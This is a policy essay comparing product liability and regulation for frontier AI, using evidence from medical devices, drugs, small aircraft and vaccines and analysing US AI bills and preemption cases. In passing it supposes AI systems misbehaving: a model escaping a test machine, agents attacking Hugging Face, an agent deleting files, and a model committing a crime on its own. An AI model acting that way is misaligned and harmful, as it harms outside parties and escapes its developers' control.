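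After Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, according to Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg. Google and Facebook gained market share, though the overall effect had faded by the end of the year. Large companies can therefore benefit from a law they did not ask for.

American AI laws include thresholds meant to avoid giving established firms an advantage. Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, more than most start-ups can afford. California and New York also reserve their strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

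Small companies find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers, but they have less to lose if they cause a disaster. Suppose a start-up with $50 million and a company with $100 billion each have a 0.2 per cent chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. The large company expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, but the start-up expects to pay only $100,000, because it can pay no more than the $50 million it has. Liability is therefore harder on start-ups when claims are small and frequent, but gives them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

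Compulsory insurance would correct this, but could shut some start-ups out of the market. If an insurer charged $200 million for a $10 billion policy, the premium would be about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue but ten times the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year. That premium would be justified if the start-up's model were that dangerous, because the public should not bear the risk just to help a new competitor. It would be unfair if the insurer charged more only because the start-up had no safety record.

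A revenue threshold is a sensible way to assign paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger and exempts many of the companies that liability deters least. Investors valued the AI developer Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. California would not treat it as a large developer until its revenue passed the threshold, however powerful its models became. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover such a company sooner, because it also counts research spending.

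## Effects on innovation and on safety

Lawsuits and safety rules both make new products more expensive and can keep useful ones off the market, but they can also make products safer. Economists have measured these effects mainly for drugs, medical devices and small aircraft, which are subject to both. The results vary with who pays for the harm, who can prevent it, and how well people already understand the product.

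### Does liability reduce invention?

The expected cost of lawsuits makes a risky new product less profitable, but it also makes a safer design more valuable. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied both effects among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised the share of revenue that companies spent on research by 15 per cent. However, the study compares different companies, and those with many new products may attract more lawsuits.

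Changes in state law provide a better test. Some states have capped what patients can win for pain and suffering when they sue a doctor. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that inventors patented fewer medical devices where the law limited doctors' liability. An earlier draft put the fall at about 14 per cent for medical instruments in states with caps. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, so caps reduced demand for them. The fall was largest in the specialties where patients sue most often. The number of very good and very poor inventions did not seem to change, so most of the lost patents were probably of middling value.

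Liability harmed invention much more when it fell on companies that supplied raw materials. In the 1980s DuPont sold polymers to Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The implants caused serious problems, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Many suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, including makers of unrelated devices.

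Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because scandals had directly reduced demand for them. In their 2019 draft, they estimated that implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, so the shortage of materials probably caused much of the fall. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, since implants were a tiny part of its business.

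Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year by selling material for a heart valve, and expects lawsuits over the valve to cost it $1 million a year. The supplier will stop selling the material even if the valve is worth $50 million a year to patients. The valve maker could promise to cover the supplier's losses, but a small company's promise is worth little if a disaster would bankrupt it.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. At $10 million per life, the lawsuits against suppliers would have had to save about 410 lives a year to justify that loss. They probably saved far fewer, because the suppliers were not responsible for testing the implants.

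### Less innovation or different innovation

Product liability lawsuits can lead companies to invent less, or to keep inventing but work on different problems. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found both effects among 45 leading makers of medical devices between 1995 and 2020. Sixteen of the companies faced large groups of lawsuits over particular types of device.

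In an ordinary year, a company had a 37 per cent chance of asking the FDA to clear or approve a new device of one of these types. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. Competitors that sold the same type of device also introduced fewer new ones, but their decline was half as large. Companies did not cut back on other types of device.

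The sued companies did not patent less during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reported deaths and injuries. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use may explain some of that drop. But deaths and injuries also fell as a share of all reported problems, which is better evidence that the devices had become safer.

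The lawsuits therefore redirected research towards safety while delaying new products. Part of the delay may have been deliberate, because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence against the company despite rules restricting such evidence. The rate of new products returned to its earlier level about two years after the lawsuits ended, so shorter cases would have let patients benefit sooner.

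From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device file some incident reports in an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. More public reports of injuries were associated with a higher chance of litigation, but more unpublished reports were not. Confidential reports of AI incidents would probably do just as little to help plaintiffs.

### Does liability make products safer?

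Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) argues that liability adds little to the safety of many widely sold products. A car maker whose cars catch fire loses customers and attracts regulators even if nobody sues. The paper reviews studies of three industries in which lawsuits had increased sharply.

| Product | Growth in liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
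| Cars | Lawsuits over crash injuries increased between 1950 and 1988 | No measurable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year to 217 a year | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

Since lawsuits are so expensive to run, Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability for such products often costs more than it is worth.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the studies did not test this conclusion. The studies compared product safety under stricter liability with product safety under ordinary negligence law. None of them covered a situation in which injured customers could not sue at all. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even without liability, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs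 to choose from.

Goldberg and Zipursky pointed out that if lawsuits and regulation do the same job, this is as much a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish lawsuits. They cited a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives, which found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. The study also found that liability often gave companies no clear direction.

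Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence cannot support abolishing liability, but it does cast doubt on the idea that stricter liability always makes products safer. The case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, as Polinsky and Shavell accepted, because strangers cannot punish the company by buying from a competitor. It would therefore be stronger in a lawsuit by Hugging Face against OpenAI than in one by a chatbot's user.

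### When owners of small aircraft could no longer sue

Accidents also depend on how carefully people use a product, and someone who expects compensation may take less care. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 allowed economists to study this effect separately. The act ended most claims against manufacturers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. A manufacturer can hardly improve a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a change in accidents at that age should come from how owners and pilots behave.

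Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used this cut-off to measure the effect of losing the right to sue. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper found that owners of these older aircraft flew less often, particularly at night, and that their pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

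Some of the fall in accidents therefore came from people giving up flights they would have enjoyed. The study also cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because they had designed the planes long before.

Liability can also affect safety by making new products too expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argued that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 per cent, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimated that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

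Lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the collapse in sales. Fuel prices and interest rates also rose, and buyers could choose from a large stock of second-hand planes. American manufacturers shipped about 2,800 small aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994 but only a sixth as many as in 1978. The partial recovery does not show how much the lawsuits mattered, because manufacturers remained liable for newer planes.

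People could respond to AI liability in a similar way. If lawsuits made new models much more expensive or restrictive, some customers would keep using older models. Others would run models with published weights and could remove the developer's safeguards.

### Does regulation reduce invention?

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for most of this fall, and argued that it had kept few ineffective drugs off the market.

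Critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that other countries had seen declines too. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have seen the same decline as Britain without its stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, rather than raising it sixfold as the American figures alone might suggest.

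Approval can also increase demand, because doctors and patients are more willing to use a product that an independent agency has tested. Counts of new drugs do not measure how much this added demand is worth to the companies that win approval.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closest to comparing regulation with liability directly. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs them about $75 million on average. Makers of most Class II devices only have to show that their device is similar to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million. Makers of Class I devices usually just register. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved established device types to a lower class.

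| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and applications rose by 140–315% | Patents rose modestly |
| New companies entering | Up about 600%, from a very low level | Up 72% |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |

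Surprisingly, devices became safer after the FDA almost stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to their makers becoming easier to sue. While their devices were in Class II, makers could often defend themselves in court by showing they had followed the FDA's requirements. They lost this defence when the devices moved to Class I. Large companies then produced many more safety inventions. Small companies improved less, and more of the claims against them ended in bankruptcy, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts.

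A later change supports this explanation. In 2015 the FDA relaxed its rules for a group of devices whose makers already lacked the legal defence, and safety did not improve.

In this case, replacing regulation with liability produced more invention and less harm. But the FDA had chosen devices that it considered low-risk, and engineers already knew how these devices failed. Rogers estimated that moving a device from Class III to Class II made it more dangerous if that type of device was less than about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. Frontier AI models are much newer, and researchers are still discovering how they fail.

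Software companies have also responded strongly to regulation. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Android store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The economists estimated that app users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. They did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so the study does not show whether the law's benefits outweighed this loss.

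Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies also fell relative to investment in American ones. This comparison may exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two grows by $20 million although total investment stays the same.

### Early evidence from AI

AI companies have already changed some products after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. In October, while Garcia's case and others were pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These look like redirected innovation, since both companies kept developing chatbots but made them safer or more restricted for children. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, because the Federal Trade Commission had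 opened an inquiry covering both companies and legislators were proposing new rules.

Regulation has affected releases too. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but its licence does not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly. When Meta withheld an earlier model from Europe in 2024, it blamed unpredictable regulation. European developers lost access to a useful free model, but the public gained little safety because anyone elsewhere could still download and modify it.

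Insurers have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business insurance. A hospital whose policy has this exclusion would have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes itself, buy separate cover, or persuade the developer to accept the risk. It might use AI more carefully or not use it at all.

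Investors have been less cautious. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion nine months after the ruling that let Garcia's product claims go forward and a month after SB 53 took effect. Neither event stopped them from funding a leading developer. The valuation does not show how much they would have invested without the ruling or the law, or whether smaller companies found it harder to raise money.

### Which industries resemble AI?

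Galasso and Luo suggested that AI start-ups that build on another company's model could, like makers of medical implants, lose suppliers that fear being sued. For example, a frontier developer might earn $50,000 a year from a start-up that makes a medical chatbot but risk a $100 million lawsuit. If the start-up could not pay, patients would sue the developer, which might stop serving medical companies altogether.

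But DuPont sold an ordinary material with many uses and had no part in designing the jaw implants. A frontier developer trains the model that gives the medical advice and can often make it safer. Copying the 1998 exemption for suppliers would therefore protect a company that could have prevented the harm. A narrower exemption could cover mistakes the start-up introduced when it modified the model.

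Small aircraft are a useful comparison for AI when users control much of the danger. A programmer who gives an AI agent access to a company's files can limit what it may delete, and might be less careful if the agent's developer had to pay for every mistake. The comparison does not fit Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents that attacked it.

Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back AI innovation at least as much as liability. Rogers's results support this for established products whose makers can pay for the harm they cause. Large AI developers can pay for many ordinary accidents, so liability may work well for familiar failures such as an agent deleting a customer's files. For catastrophic risks, frontier models are more like new Class III medical devices than established products, and their developers could not pay for the harm.

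## When approval or compliance should block a lawsuit: drugs, devices and vaccines

American law usually lets an injured customer sue a company even if the company obeyed every safety rule. It makes exceptions for some products, including childhood vaccines and the most closely reviewed medical devices, and several AI bills would create new exceptions for developers or their auditors.

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

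Negligence per se lets a plaintiff rely on the violation of a safety law only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep overboard because the shipowner had not put them in pens. The law required pens, but only to stop animals from infecting each other, so the owner of the sheep lost the case.

Obeying a safety law is weaker evidence of care than breaking one is of negligence. A driver who does 60 miles an hour in thick fog may be negligent even if the speed limit is 65. Safety rules are usually minimums, and legislators cannot foresee every danger. A jury can therefore take compliance into account and still find the defendant negligent.

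This difference could discourage AI developers from making firm promises in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. Suppose one developer promises to isolate every machine it uses for hacking tests, while another promises only to "manage the risk". If a model escapes from a machine that was not isolated at each company, only the first developer has clearly broken its plan, and therefore the law. A victim could try to claim negligence per se against that developer alone, although both were equally careless. The developer might answer, as in *Gorris*, that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, not small intrusions.

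Unlike the ordinary rule, a compliance defence protects a company that obeyed the regulations even if a jury would have found it careless. Federal preemption can have the same effect.

### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes a clause barring certain state rules. It is implied when no clause settles the matter but state and federal law conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. The Supreme Court often treats tort duties as state rules, since having to pay damages for a missing warning pressures a company to add it.

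When a federal agency decides not to require a precaution, whether people can sue over its absence depends on the agency's reason. In the 1980s the Transportation Department let car makers choose among airbags and other restraints so that the public would get used to airbags gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because the suit would have defeated that plan. The Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats, but it did not object to states requiring them. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court therefore let a man sue after a motorboat propeller killed his wife.

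### What the regulator had decided

The outcomes of the main cases on drugs, devices and pesticides also depend on what the agency decided and whether the company could have acted differently without the agency's permission.

| Case | What the regulator had decided | Could the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | A pacemaker part was similar to one already on sale | Yes |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | A particular heart catheter was safe and effective | Only if the maker broke federal rules |
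| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | A brand-name drug's label was acceptable | Yes |
| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | A generic drug and its label matched the brand-name version | No |
| *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) | A proposed warning about stress fractures was not justified | A judge had to decide what the rejection meant |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | A weedkiller's label needed no cancer warning | No |

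A 1976 law bars states from adding to or changing federal requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel*, a catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved its design and label after the full review it reserves for the riskiest devices, which took an average of 1,200 hours. The maker could not change the design without permission, so the Supreme Court blocked the suit. In *Lohr*, the pacemaker part had gone through a lighter review, averaging 20 hours, in which the FDA checked mainly whether it resembled an older device. The agency had never decided that the part's design was safe, so the patient could sue.

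Congress wrote no clause expressly blocking state lawsuits over prescription drugs. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it reached an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not tell doctors to avoid the riskier method of injection. FDA rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning first and seek approval later, so Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law. The Supreme Court said it would block a suit like hers only on clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

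A generic manufacturer must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen the warnings on its own, so the Court held in *PLIVA* that patients could not sue generic makers for inadequate warnings. Generics account for about nine in ten American prescriptions. The result is hard to defend as safety policy, because the FDA had made no separate decision about the danger. If two patients suffer the same injury from the same ingredient, only the one whose pharmacist supplied the brand-name pill can sue its maker.

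*Merck* concerned Fosamax, a bone drug that more than 500 patients blamed for unusual thigh fractures. The FDA had rejected Merck's proposed warning, which described "stress fractures", a different and usually milder injury. The Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA refused to allow that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

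### The Roundup ruling

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Supreme Court relied on *Riegel* when it reversed that result by seven votes to two in June 2026. According to Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded since 1974 that the weedkiller was unlikely to cause cancer. Federal law bars states from adding to the EPA's labelling requirements, and Monsanto could not change the label without the agency's permission.

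Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the real federal requirement was the continuing ban on misleading labels. Registration does not protect a company if the EPA later decides that its label is misleading, so in Jackson's view the EPA's approval had not settled whether the label was misleading. The majority answered that the EPA could deal with new evidence through manufacturers' reports, its own monitoring and petitions from the public.

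Unlike the FDA in *PLIVA*, the EPA had at least considered the danger at issue. But a federal appeals court found in 2022 that the EPA's conclusion about cancer was not properly supported, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the main ingredient as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Manufacturers' reports are also an imperfect safeguard. DuPont, for example, failed for years to report what it knew about PFOA.

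The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning in *Durnell* to apply to other products with similar preemption clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. If Congress adopted such a clause for AI and an agency approved particular models or warnings, developers would have a strong precedent for blocking lawsuits.

### Vioxx and Michigan's immunity law

Testing before approval cannot reveal every danger. Suppose a drug gives one user in 10,000 a heart attack and its maker tests it on 5,000 people. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them will have a heart attack, but if 20 million people later take the drug, about 2,000 will.

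The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 people found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The FDA could not then order a company to change a drug's label, and the agency and Merck did not agree on a new one until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

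In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits. Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes that same year. Regulators and courts had both acted late, but if the drug's 1999 approval had blocked the lawsuits, patients would have received nothing because of a decision officials made before they had the important evidence.

From 1996, Michigan law protected drug makers from product liability claims if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. It made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or misled the agency to win or keep approval. But in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that patients could use the fraud exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. In 2011 a Michigan court ruled that the law also barred the state from recovering what its health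 programme had spent on Vioxx.

The Michigan law is a good test of how immunity affects victims but not of how it affects safety, because Michigan has only about 3 per cent of the country's population and manufacturers sell the same drugs in every state. A company that expected $1 billion in damages nationwide without the law would still have expected about $970 million with it, so it had almost as much reason to be careful. Supporters had also hoped to keep drug companies in Michigan, but in 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its Ann Arbor laboratories, which employed about 2,100 people. Legislators voted to repeal the immunity in 2023.

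### Why Congress protected vaccine makers

In the early 1980s, parents began suing over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Many believed the whooping cough part had caused brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. By 1986 it was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

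Later research weakened the parents' case. In 2006 Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with brain damage that doctors had blamed on the vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Lawsuits had nearly ended the supply of a useful vaccine, partly over a harm it had probably not caused in many of these children.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault system, in which a family does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Officials called special masters hear claims in a federal court. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the family must prove the link. An excise tax on vaccines funds the system (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). The tax is 75 cents for each disease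 that a dose prevents, so it is $2.25 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

The programme had paid about $5.6 billion by August 2026, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA (2026)), which helps run it. Of 26,670 petitions decided since 1988, 13,310 led to compensation, averaging roughly $420,000 each. HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 imply about two awards per million doses. At the average award, that comes to about 90 cents a dose, far less than the $8 Lederle was setting aside in 1986.

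Most petitioners now win compensation. Between June 2024 and November 2025, special masters decided 1,713 petitions and awarded compensation in 85 per cent of them (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). Nearly half of those awards were settlements in cases where the health department had not conceded that the petitioner was entitled to compensation.

The vaccine injury compensation system is slower than Congress intended. In 2014 the GAO found that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. The law allows only eight special masters. It also still caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, an amount that has lost about two-thirds of its value since 1986.

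### Bruesewitz and the missing pressure to improve

A family must use the compensation programme first, but can reject its decision and sue. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures after a whooping cough vaccination in 1992. The programme denied her claim, and her parents sued Wyeth for failing to sell a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. This removed the most important of the remaining claims, although families can still sue over manufacturing faults.

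Justice Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their vaccines. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell but doesn't decide whether the company could have made a better one. The majority pointed out that the government funds vaccine research and monitors side effects. Manufacturers did replace the old whooping cough vaccine with one that caused fewer reactions. American doctors began giving it to infants in the 1990s, after the law had cut back lawsuits. But the new vaccine's protection fades faster, so a jury looking only at side effects might have misjudged which design was better.

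In October 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent vaccine sceptic, announced a new clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Better monitoring would strengthen the case for protecting manufacturers, though the payments may encourage weak reports. The secretary can also add injuries to the official list by making a rule. Adding many without good evidence would compensate people whom vaccines had not hurt and could drain the fund.

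### The pandemic programme

A 2005 law gives even stronger protection to companies that make vaccines, drugs and other products for public health emergencies. Victims can sue only for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", and must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Everyone else must apply for compensation from a separate fund, which covered Covid-19 vaccines.

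| | Childhood vaccine programme | Pandemic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to higher courts | Health officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline for most injuries | Three years after the first symptom | One year after receiving the product |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even for reasonable claims that fail | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
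| Share of decided claims eligible for compensation | 50% | 2% |

By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims with the pandemic fund. It had decided 8,004, found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two programmes receive different claims, so the gap does not show how many valid claims the pandemic fund rejected. But the fund's one-year filing deadline and its failure to cover legal fees make it much harder for injured people to win.

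Governments have a good reason to protect companies that must develop products quickly in an emergency, but that does not justify giving people injured by those products less help than people injured by a childhood vaccine. A public fund could pay both groups on the same terms without exposing the manufacturers to lawsuits.

### When a shield is defensible

A lawsuit can test whether a company's precautions were adequate, uncover new evidence, push the company to respond to it, and compensate the victim. A law that blocks the suit is easiest to defend if the government does each of these jobs another way. The agency should have reviewed the specific danger, keep monitoring it, and be able to reopen its decision, and victims should have another source of compensation.

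| | Did the agency review the danger? | Does it keep watching? | Can it reopen the decision? | Does a fund pay victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Pandemic products | Yes, often quickly | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Fully reviewed devices | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generic drugs | Not separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Roundup | Yes, though a court faulted its reasoning | Partly through company reports | Yes | No |

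Only the childhood vaccine programme comes close to meeting all these conditions. The case for shielding manufacturers from lawsuits was also unusually strong, because they were leaving the market and vaccines protect even people who never receive them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also thought that vaccines might justify full protection from liability.

### How the AI bills would treat lawsuits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI supported, comes closest to treating a published safety plan as government approval. Its conditions include a requirement that the developer follow its published plan. The plan would need only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, risk limits and precautions, and no official would have to approve it. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) considered these conditions a very low bar.

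The shield would apply only to disasters, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If a model acting alone committed a crime that killed 99 people, a careless developer could owe $990 million, at $10 million per life. If the crime killed 100 people, the developer could owe nothing, even though deterrence requires liability to increase with harm.

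The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), Senator Lummis's bill on AI used by professionals, would protect a developer only if it published two documents before releasing its model. One describes the model's training data, tests and limitations, and the other contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures. No agency would check any of this before the protection applied.

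The bill would give a developer 30 days to update the documents after it discovers a serious new failure. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model confuses two dosage units. If a patient receives a wrong dose on March 20, the developer is still protected unless it was reckless. If it has not updated the documents by March 31 and another patient is hurt on April 10, that patient can sue, but must prove that the missing update caused the injury. Either patient could sue the doctor, but would recover nothing from the doctor if the doctor had used the model reasonably. The bill creates no fund to compensate patients in such cases.

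California's SB 813 originally would have shielded developers of certified AI systems from liability. In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful. They also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. By May 2025 the bill had dropped the shield, and certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

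The governor signed a much weaker version of SB 813 in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet the standards does not by itself make a developer liable. The signed version is therefore close to the ordinary rule on compliance, under which a jury can consider good conduct but decides how much weight to give it.

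### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, contains no general shield for developers. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The word "new" could mean only laws passed after the federal act, but the sponsors intended more than that. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

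The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence law fits that description, so Hugging Face could probably still sue OpenAI for failing to isolate its test. A state law making developers strictly liable for catastrophes would target them, but it would probably survive too, because it covers who pays for harm and does not deal with disclosure, audits or reports.

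A claim that a careful developer would have hired an outside auditor is less certain to survive preemption. The bill bars any "other requirement" about auditing, and the Supreme Court has treated tort duties as requirements. The bill's exception for general laws should protect the claim, but in *Geier* the Court found implied preemption even though the statute had a clause preserving lawsuits. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the bill that it does not displace state tort claims, directly or by implication.

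The bill does give strong protection from lawsuits to the licensed organisations that would audit the largest developers. If a catastrophe followed a careless audit, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the 2005 pandemic law, which requires, among other things, an intentional act for a wrongful purpose. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the auditor. An auditor that followed the rules would be immune by definition, and victims could not begin discovery until the auditor had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

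The case for some protection is reasonable, because an auditor paid a few million dollars cannot insure against a $100 billion disaster and might refuse the work. But the bill would protect even grossly careless auditors, and it creates no fund for their victims. The developer would remain liable, though it might be unable to pay. Capping auditors' liability at several times their fees would keep them in business and still give them a reason to be careful. The Commerce Department could also revoke a bad auditor's licence, which may deter carelessness more than lawsuits would.

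### Is a safety plan like drug approval?

The FDA examines evidence about a particular drug and can keep it off the market. A frontier safety plan covers all of a company's models, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve it. Such a plan is much closer to the lighter review in *Lohr*, where the agency had never decided that the device was safe, than to the reviews in *Riegel* and *Durnell*.

Under the stricter FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans, and the largest developers would need continuing audits of whether their precautions make their models' benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks. The department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. These powers would help the government watch for danger and respond to it, but the bill would not justify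 protecting developers from lawsuits, because no agency would have to decide that a model was safe before its release and the bill provides no money for victims.

A licensing system could justify a narrow shield from lawsuits. Suppose an agency tested a model, found that it could not significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and approved it on that basis. The shield could then block lawsuits over biological attacks, but not over cyberattacks if the agency had never considered that risk. The developer would lose the shield if it had withheld evidence or changed the model enough to need another review.

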